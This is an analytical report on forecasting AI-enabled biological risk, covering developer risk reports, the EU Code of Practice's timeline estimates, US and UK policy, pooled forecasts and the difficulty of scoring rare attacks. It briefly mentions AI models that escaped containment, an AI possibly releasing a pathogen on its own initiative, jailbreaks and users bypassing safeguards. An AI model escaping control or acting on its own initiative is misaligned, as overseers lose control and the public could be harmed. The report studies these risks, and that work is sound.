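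Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review part of the draft with access to internal documents and messages. The review, which took 24 minutes, described part of the text as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The review gave outsiders facts they would not otherwise have learned, but it was not independent, because Anthropic trained the model.

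The company disclosed the gap in its filters and raised its ratings, so its record does not suggest that it simply hides bad news. The report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company. But a conflict of interest can also affect honest people by influencing which questions they think to ask. The February report left out the contractor platforms because nobody had considered them as a source of risk.

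Outsiders may look for weaknesses in different places than the company does. Mowshowitz observes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new jailbreaks. Independent forecasters with similar access could estimate the chance that someone finds another unfiltered route, or a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests, before the next Risk Report. These questions would resolve within months and show whether the company or the outsiders had judged the safeguards more accurately.

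## How far governments use forecasts

There is clear evidence that government rules invite developers to forecast AI-enabled biological risk, because a European Union code commits some developers to estimate when their models will become more dangerous. There is partial evidence that officials receive such forecasts. No government appears to have publicly based a decision about an AI model on one.

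### Timeline estimates in the EU Code

The EU published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, its main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for the most capable models. Companies that sign the code must write a framework, similar to a scaling policy, that divides each major risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds.

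Under Measure 1.1, the framework must also include a forecast for each risk that has tiers. The developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts pooled with other developers. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecasts must cover biological risk, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are one of four risks for which every signatory must define tiers.

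An estimate given as a range, such as "2028 to 2030", leaves out the chance of an earlier arrival, which a probability distribution would include.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the estimate might cover. Its first biological tier covers models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it does about as well as Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent on biology benchmarks, unless other evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. A developer with such a model needs a second tier, and METR suggests one for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

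Most leading developers would therefore have to forecast how much their models will help experts, and evidence about beginners is a poor guide to that. Active Site's trial also raises doubts about the presumption that mid-2025 models had reached the first tier, because beginners in the trial gained little from them. A developer that accepted this evidence might decide that its own mid-2025 models had not reached that tier, and it would then have to forecast a different event.

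A forecast can also create a duty to act. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must take appropriate measures before going ahead with a model if its risks are unacceptable or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. A developer that expects to reach a risk tier next spring will find it hard to justify not preparing safeguards. The rule is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to predict later dates.

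### Trends, probabilities and past accuracy

Measure 3.1 covers information that does not come from testing the model itself. Samwald and colleagues list eight ways to gather it, including literature reviews, expert panels and "forecasting of general trends". They mention trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use. Signatories must gather this information, but they can do so without forecasting any trends.

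Trend forecasts would help with the dates in Measure 1.1, since models usually become more capable with more computing power and better algorithms. They would help much less in estimating the probability of an epidemic, which also depends on motive and materials.

Signatories have to estimate that probability separately. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they can do so in words. A developer could comply by rating a risk "moderate", or by calling its probability "unlikely" and its impact "high". Anthropic's published odds on a novel weapon are therefore more precise than the Code requires.

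Developers must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should account for uncertainties, including the Code's example of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If developers took this seriously, they would track the accuracy of their own forecasts, and they would treat the 2025 study's inaccurate forecast about the virology exam as a reason to leave a wide margin.

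### What the law itself requires

The timeline estimates come from the Code, not the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act applies to models that pose systemic risk, which currently means those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the article requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A developer could do all four without giving a date or a numerical probability.

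Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show it another way. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek, which have both released capable open-weight models, are not on the list, so they have not committed to estimating these dates.

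Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that have signed face regulatory pressure to keep the commitment. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by fines, began to apply in August 2026. A signatory that left out its timeline would be an obvious first target for enforcement.

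Following the Code still doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can give companies a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they have complied. This contradicts CSET, which wrote in 2025 that the Code's signatories would get this presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

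Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office should therefore already hold a timeline estimate for biological risk from every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model. The public may never see these estimates, so outside researchers may be unable to score them. CSET notes that developers have to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. Anthropic's public scaling policy contains no such timeline, so if the company has given the AI Office one, it is in another document.

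### A shared forecast

The AI Office chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. The Forecasting Research Institute presented at the taskforce's meeting on 27 March 2026. Participants discussed producing anonymous, pooled forecasts once or twice a year and what these would mean for compliance.

Pooling developers' forecasts could improve them because each developer knows things that outsiders and rivals do not, such as how much computing power it will use for its next model. Developers are unlikely to share such plans openly, but they might share a probability if nobody could trace it back to them. Anonymity would also weaken their incentive to predict a late date.

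How the AI Office combined the answers would matter a lot. Suppose five developers give these chances of exceeding the next biological tier within a year:

| Developer | Chance within a year |
|---|---|
| A | 5% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 10% |
| D | 20% |
| E | 60% |

A government mainly needs to know when the first such model will arrive, and the median of 10% makes that seem far off. If the five developers' chances are independent, the chance that at least one crosses the tier is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4), or about 75%. Even if they are strongly linked, it can't be below 60%, because one developer alone has a 60% chance. A pooled forecast should therefore include a direct question about the first developer to reach a tier, or at least show the full spread of answers.

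Anonymity also has drawbacks. In this example, the AI Office would know that one developer expected to cross the tier soon, but not which one, so it could not ask that company about its safeguards. No one could find out which companies forecast well, either. The AI Office could solve the first problem by comparing the pooled answers with the timelines in each company's own framework. If the anonymous answers were consistently earlier than the official timelines, that would suggest companies were giving the regulator later dates than they believed.

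Taking part in a pooled forecast would probably not be enough to comply with Measure 1.1. Under the Code's wording, a developer may take pooled forecasts into account but must still estimate dates for its own models and justify them. A wrong forecast would probably not be a breach in itself, since the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change.

One pooled forecast a year would fit the Code's timetable, because signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. But it would be slow compared with the pace of new models.

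The AI Office does not appear to have set up the exercise. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), an account of the July meeting, does not mention it, and the Commission's account of a November meeting of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office does not either.

### Claims about competitors

The July meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses, such as the one that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

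The AI Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August. According to Digital Magazin (2026), a German trade publication, a developer that wants to use the clause will have to meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and pointing to a competitor will not be enough. But the AI Office has not settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

Such a method could include a conditional forecast. The developer would estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic if it kept its safeguards and if it relaxed them, assuming in both cases that the competitor's model stayed available. An independent group could make the same two estimates. Without estimates like these, the AI Office would have to judge a claim about a very small change in risk from a qualitative description.

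At the same meeting, the AI Office explained how developers could use data on how people use a released model to assess its risks. The Code already commits signatories to make best efforts to collect information that would improve their timeline estimates. Usage data could also help estimate motive, the weakest part of Righetti's model, if developers counted the users, excluding researchers and testers, who persistently sought dangerous help.

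### The United States

American rules focus on testing models and making developers describe their methods. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. The access can begin up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The framework tests capabilities and doesn't appear to require a probability or a timeline.

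Developers can't build a major safeguard in thirty days, so a government that wanted them to have one ready would need the kind of estimate that the EU Code requires, a year or more before the model exists.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They choose the method, so they can base the framework on capability thresholds without estimating how likely an epidemic is. The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same "foreseeable and material" wording as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and neither sets a probability. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the summaries don't have to include forecasts.

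New York's RAISE Act is also mainly a transparency law. Transformer groups it with SB 53 as a model for the disclosure rules in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026.

That draft would have gone further by requiring regular audits, in which government-licensed auditors would check whether a developer was following its own framework and whether its measures were adequate for catastrophic risks. An auditor can check compliance from records, but judging adequacy requires deciding how much risk remains and how much is too much, and a forecast would be useful for that. Transformer's account of the draft mentions no numerical standard for adequacy, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. The June text also didn't require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

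Congress has since moved towards giving the government more direct control. By early December 2026, there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To set such a limit sensibly, officials would need to predict what faster growth would lead to.

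### The United Kingdom

The British government already publishes probabilities of deliberate attacks. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, sorts emergencies the country might face into five bands of likelihood. For malicious risks, officials base their estimate of the chance of an attack within two years on the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. These are roughly the same factors as in Righetti's staged model.

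The table places some of the earlier forecasts in the register's bands. The comparison is only about scale, because the register covers emergencies affecting the UK, while the surveys asked about an epidemic starting anywhere.

| Forecast | Yearly risk | Risk over two years | Register's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the later panel | 0.005% | 0.01% | Below 0.2% |
| Median baseline | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1% |
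| Half of non-experts can make a virus, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Upper quartile of the later panel | 1% | 2% | 1% to 5% |
| Half of non-experts can make a virus, without added safeguards | 1.25% | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |

The bands are wide enough to accommodate much of the disagreement among forecasters. They are also narrow enough that the reduction the 2025 experts expected from safeguards would move the risk down a band. But the yearly risk could rise almost fivefold, from just over 0.1% to just under 0.5%, and stay in the same band.

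The register is for emergency planning and doesn't set rules for AI developers. Its bands describe the risk of an attack whether or not the attacker uses AI. To learn how much AI adds to that risk, officials would need to estimate it twice, with different assumptions about what AI can do.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, mainly tests the capabilities of frontier models and researches safeguards, so it can tell officials what a model can do and how easily users can get round its protections. It also helped to produce the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of possible futures for policymakers. The Office reports that departments across government have used an earlier set of these scenarios to test their policies.

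Scenarios are useful for finding policies that would fail in some plausible future. For instance, a department could ask whether its plans for DNA screening would still work if people could download very capable models. But a scenario does not need a probability, so the exercise can reveal a weakness in a policy without showing whether it is worth paying to fix.

The main rules and bodies differ in what they ask for or produce:

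| | Main form of evidence |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capability tests and a risk assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | Timelines, capability tests, and probabilities in words or numbers |
| US federal framework | Voluntary capability tests |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A description of the developer's own method |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A description of the method, and an audit |
| UK National Risk Register | Officials' own probability bands |
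| UK AI Security Institute | Capability tests |

### Whether officials rely on forecasts

Forecasters say their work reaches governments. Forecasting AI Futures' *Powerful Predictions* quotes one group that shares its results with policymakers but focuses on specialists in think tanks, companies and government rather than on direct work with policymakers. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index that AIRO uses, also describes contact with policymakers in its report on 2023. Both accounts are self-reported and concern AI progress in general more than biological harm.

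The March taskforce meeting is better evidence that officials have at least considered forecasts, because the AI Office chairs the taskforce. The AI Office also receives signatories' frameworks. It is not public whether anyone there compares the timelines in them or asks a company to defend an implausible one.

A decision relies on a forecast only if a sufficiently different forecast would have changed it. The EU's first enforcement steps do not seem to have relied on forecasts in this sense. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about past incidents in which their models had escaped containment, and about what the companies had changed as a result. In late November, the scientific panel was still deciding what its first work on chemical and biological risks should be.

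The AI Office gives other official bodies regular updates on the technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes one that covered AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such updates could lead officials to act earlier, but they describe the current state of AI, so officials would still have to work out how it is likely to develop. Uuk also reports on an open letter that urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. A timeline estimate is harder to verify than most declarations, since regulators can inspect a test result immediately but must wait to see whether a predicted date was right.

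The United States has acted much more forcefully. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Officials must have had some view of what could happen if the models stayed available, but they may not have estimated its probability. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders are unlikely to learn how officials weigh such risks.

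Governments may also rely on forecasts in secret, particularly on biological weapons, where much of the evidence about motive is classified. They could still publish enough to show how a forecast affected a decision. For example, a government making the case for compulsory DNA screening could state how much it expects screening to reduce the yearly risk, and the smallest reduction that would justify the law's cost.

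## Why rare, deliberate attacks are hard to forecast

Deliberate epidemics are hard to forecast because one almost certainly won't happen in any given year, and whether one does depends largely on people who hide their intentions. If a government published an estimate of how much DNA screening would reduce the yearly risk, it could not find out afterwards whether the estimate was right, and better surveys would not solve this problem.

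### How long it would take to score a forecast

A yearly risk of 0.3% means about one epidemic in 333 years, and a risk of 1.5% means about one in 67. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, these were the median expert's baseline and the forecast if AI matched the top virologists. Suppose one forecaster believes 0.3%, another believes 1.5%, and a year passes without an epidemic. The forecasters had given that outcome probabilities of 0.997 and 0.985. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other:

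0.997 ÷ 0.985 = 1.012

Someone who began the year thinking the two forecasters were equally likely to be right should now give the lower forecast a 50.3% chance of being right. Each further year without an attack raises the odds in its favor by the same small percentage.

| Odds in favour of 0.3% over 1.5% | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 57 |
| 3 to 1 | 91 |
| 10 to 1 | 190 |
| 20 to 1 | 247 |

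Even if the true annual risk were 0.3%, the chance of going 247 years without an epidemic would be only 48%. A single epidemic would multiply the odds in favour of the higher forecast by five, cancelling the evidence from about 133 years without one. Both forecasts are also about 2028, so a 2040 without an epidemic would hardly test them, because the AI and safeguards would be different.

Researchers can learn much faster by scoring forecasts of more common events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that most DNA providers will refuse a test order next year, and another gives 20%. The result would favour the first forecaster by three to one if most providers refuse, and the second by two to one if they don't. This one test would separate them as well as 57 to 91 quiet years would separate the other pair. Williams suggests several questions of this kind, including how many DNA companies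 screen orders voluntarily and how many people graduate with virology degrees.

With this approach, a forecaster can be right about the intermediate event but wrong about the epidemic. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial and identified the most accurate fifth. The middle half of that group's estimates of the yearly risk still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. Knowing which forecasters best understood beginners' laboratory skills did little to show whose risk forecast to believe, presumably because much of the disagreement is about other things, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

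### Why panels disagree

In the full group that Parry and colleagues surveyed, the middle half of the forecasts of yearly risk ran from 0.005% to 1%. The historical record can't show which of these forecasts is right. No biological weapon is known to have killed 100,000 people, but 80 years without such an attack would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any constant yearly risk up to about 3.7%, which is well above that whole range.

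In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters, debated such questions from June to October 2022. Williams reports that they disagreed about what to count as a past case. Some wanted to count only confirmed uses of biological weapons, while others wanted to include suspected uses or failed attempts. Most counted only events that would have met the question's own definition, which gave them a historical rate of zero for most of the weapons questions.

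At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median biological risk expert gave 10.25%. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, the medians were 0.01% and 1%. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk had fallen about tenfold, while the experts' had risen slightly. However, only 14 participants were experts on biological risk, and more than half of them were graduate students. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, so a few people dropping out could have moved the experts' median.

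The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, roughly 80 million people, by the same date. Laboratory accidents could explain part of the difference. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates to specific routes, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

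A more recent survey produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The researchers, from institutions including MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and answer again. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe within five years at 21% on average, or 12% if governments and companies took "pragmatic" measures against AI risks. Spread evenly, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, 15 times the median in the trial survey.

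The surveys asked about such different events that nobody should read this as a fifteenfold disagreement:

| Survey | Event | Period | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial survey | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.3% (median) |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.25% (median) |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | By 2030 | 1.22% (median) |
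| 2026 Delphi survey | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21% (mean) |

The event forecast in the tournament is about 800 times as deadly as the one in the trial survey. The Delphi survey defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy, so a computer virus that did enough financial damage would qualify, even though it isn't biological. The Delphi figure is also a mean, not a median.

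The form of the Delphi question may have raised the answers further. Participants divided their probability among five levels of severity, so someone who had no idea and spread it evenly would have put 20% on the worst level. Experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and 18 of them at least 10%. Added up, those figures imply at least two catastrophes by late 2030, although one disaster could count under several risks. The survey will therefore be easier to check than most in this field, at least for deaths and financial losses.

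Asking every panel the same question would show how much of the gap is real disagreement. Some of the gap may not matter for a particular decision. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh the danger of new biological weapons. The experts' forecasts implied 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters', but the benefits were larger under both. The experts' implied yearly risk of extinction was 140 times as high, and when extinction was considered, whether the benefits were larger could depend on which group's forecasts were used.

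### Attackers who respond to defences

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a computer model that assessed the risk of terrorists releasing each of 28 biological agents. The model broke an attack into stages and used specialists' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make each choice. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the model and advised the department in 2008 to fix the model's faults before basing decisions on it.

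The committee's main objection was that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, watch what defenders do and change their plans. The probability that an attacker chooses a given course of action should therefore be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should model what the attacker wants and knows, then work out how the attacker would respond to each new defence.

DHS (2008) disagreed, replying that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that risk analysis specialists were divided on the method. It also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm. Even the US government can't always predict that, so such a model amounts to planning for the worst case.

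In a made-up example, attackers can use route A, where 10% of attempts succeed, or route B, where 8% do. 70% choose A, so 9.4% of all attempts succeed. The government then closes route A completely.

| What the attackers who would have used A do | Share of attempts that succeed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Try A anyway and fail | 2.4% | 74% |
| Half switch to B | 5.2% | 45% |
| All switch to B | 8.0% | 15% |

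The top row comes from a model with fixed probabilities, and the bottom row comes from assuming the committee's intelligent attacker. The department's argument about ignorance suggests a result in between. Any forecast of what an AI safeguard achieves has the same uncertainty. Forecasters can deal with it by estimating how many attackers would switch, and by checking whether the safeguard is still worth its cost if all of them do.

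Righetti accounts for this only partly, by assuming that novices become more willing to attack once AI can help them. His review of earlier work also suggests modesty about such forecasts. Specialists using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that gets the same Brier score whether or not an attack occurs.

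Adaptation also makes forecasts harder to score. The National Research Council's committee believed that all the model's assumptions would change after a first attack. If so, that attack would let us see which forecasters had been right, but it would also make their forecasts outdated.

### What misuse reports add about motive

Nobody knows how many people want to cause an epidemic, and participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about why anyone would. Many thought biological weapons had little strategic value because they are hard to aim. Others thought such weapons might appeal to states without nuclear weapons, or to people who want to kill indiscriminately.

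AI developers can see some of the people who ask for help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse in seven areas, including biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five biological case studies, all involving researchers whose work could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users had bypassed regional restrictions and tried to disguise the purpose of their research.

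These cases are evidence that trained people seek this help, which matters because so much of the forecasting is about novices. They don't establish that anyone intended an attack, and they don't provide a rate. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The company has more data on cybercrime, where it analysed 832 accounts it had banned in a year, but these included only accounts with enough detail to study.

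The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and the law doesn't require it to.

If ChatGPT has several hundred million users, hundreds of requests come to roughly one per million users. Righetti assumed that, with AI's help, 0.02 people per million in the general public would attempt an attack each year. The two figures would match if one in 50 of the people asking were serious. That is possible, but it does little to confirm the assumption, because the count includes requests about poisons, many of the people asking may have been curious or testing the model, and a careful attacker would not ask so plainly.

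Trends in the share of users flagged could be more informative than totals. If a developer applied the same detection rule for several years and the share of users it flagged doubled, forecasters would have a reason to raise their estimates of how common malicious intent is, even if the rule missed most dangerous users. The developer would have to keep running the old rule alongside each improved one so that forecasters didn't mistake better detection for an increase in malicious intent.

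### Routes that the forecasts leave out

Righetti's model excludes all states. It also excludes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, because more than five members worked on the weapons. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median forecast for the number of biological attacks causing more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was 0.15 for states and 0.038 for everyone else. On those figures, states account for about four-fifths of the expected attacks at that scale.

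Whole-event surveys are broader. Parry and colleagues counted accidents as well as attacks, and their question didn't exclude states. But when they asked how the risk would change, they asked about beginners using chatbots. A forecaster could therefore include state programmes in the 0.3% without having to say how AI would affect those programmes.

Specialised biological design tools get even less attention. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interviewed or consulted 21 experts in late 2025. It describes significant advances in these tools and says researchers are connecting chatbots to their laboratory work. A trial that gives beginners a chatbot and a well-known task can't measure how much a design tool helps a skilled team.

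The omission is harmless for some decisions, such as a company's choice of filters for its chatbot. The company needs to know what the chatbot adds to the risk, and can ignore accidents in laboratories that don't use it. The omission matters more to a government dividing a budget, because filters on a commercial chatbot would do little about a state that trains its own models, while disease surveillance and vaccines would help whatever the source. Separate forecasts for states, skilled groups, novices and accidents would help the government compare these measures, even if the forecast for states were little more than a guess.

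### Evidence that is too dangerous to share

The organisers of the 2022 tournament worried that written reasons for expecting the worst biological disasters might guide attackers. They therefore moved the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens to separate surveys that didn't ask for reasons. This meant participants could not openly debate the extinction question, which produced the hundredfold disagreement. On the question about 1% of humanity, which they could debate, the experts' median was only about two and a half times the superforecasters'. Secrecy may not be the reason for the larger gap, since extinction is the harder question, but it prevented the debate that would usually help explain the disagreement.

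Secrecy also makes a forecast hard to check, as with the input whose details Righetti withheld. The National Research Council made a related criticism of Homeland Security, which had reported the risk from each agent only relative to the others. Homeland Security left out the constant needed to convert these figures to absolute risks, so nobody could reproduce the results or tell whether the risks were large or small.

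A small panel with security clearance could partly solve this problem. Its members would forecast the risk from public evidence, read the secret evidence, forecast again, and publish only the two sets of forecasts. If the median rose from 0.3% to 2%, outsiders would learn that the secret evidence was alarming, but not what it contained. They would still have to trust that the panel and its reading material were well chosen, so the panel should include people known to disagree. If the members still disagreed after reading the same files, missing information would not be the main cause of their dispute.

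### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose forecasters put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5%, and the government responds with safeguards that cut it to 0.4%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 86% at the original risk and 96% at the reduced one. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence about both the warning and the safeguards, though critics will take it to show that the forecasters exaggerated.

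A reassuring forecast can also make itself wrong. If a government drops its screening rules because it believes a forecast of 0.1%, the risk may rise above 0.1%. This error is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed until an attack happens.

Forecasters can state what they assume about policy, so that a forecast such as "1.5% if governments add no safeguards" is not refuted when governments add them. Williams regards the lack of such conditions as a limitation of the 2022 tournament, where participants had to guess which policies would exist and include that guess in a single estimate.

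When forecasters estimate risk under alternative policies, nobody can score the forecast for the policy that was not adopted, and forecasters who know this may take less care over it. Intermediate events also help with this problem. If some countries require screening and others don't, researchers can send test orders to companies in both and compare the results with what forecasters expected under each policy. The countries may differ in other ways, but the comparison provides some evidence about both forecasts.

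### The case against using numbers at all

Some researchers think the evidence is too weak to justify worrying about biological risk from AI, let alone estimating its probability. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes this case most fully. It reviews four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack, three of which involved the same consultancy. One study found potential for harm but did not compare the chatbots with the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's of 100 made that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving its sample size.

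Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early step toward harm, and that no study had linked it to success at the later steps. They found the biological design tools of the time brittle. Even AlphaFold's predicted protein structures were less useful for drug design than structures measured in a laboratory. They concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk, and called for research on the whole chain from intention to harm. Several of them worked for AI developers, but most of these arguments can be checked independently.

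Zhang and colleagues have since measured gains on computer-based tasks, so it is no longer true that chatbots add nothing measurable to a search engine. But the Active Site trial tested the link that Peppin and colleagues had said was missing, and found little benefit in the laboratory. Their warning against inferring danger from access to information was therefore sound, at least for the models of mid-2025. However, a lack of significant results in small studies was never good evidence of safety, and the 2024 review is weak evidence about models released two years later.

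The usual answer to sceptics is that decisions about safeguards imply an estimate of the risk even when nobody states one. The safeguards in the earlier cost example remove 68% of the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. A government that would buy them for $2 billion a year but not for $10 billion is acting as if the yearly risk were between about 0.34% and 1.7%, provided it values lives as Righetti does and considers only the costs and benefits. The government may never have considered that range, and its critics can't dispute it until someone works it out.

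Sceptics can accept this and still object to publishing a forecast, because readers may forget how little evidence supports it. Saeri and colleagues caution in a footnote that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. But their discussion section compares those percentages with other industries' risk limits and concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many frameworks. A reader who missed the footnote could mistake the 10% for a measurement.

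Although the National Research Council's committee criticized the department's model, it still wanted numerical estimates. It doubted that anyone could predict precise probabilities of terrorism, or needed to, but it thought that the people managing the risk "need some sense of the magnitude".
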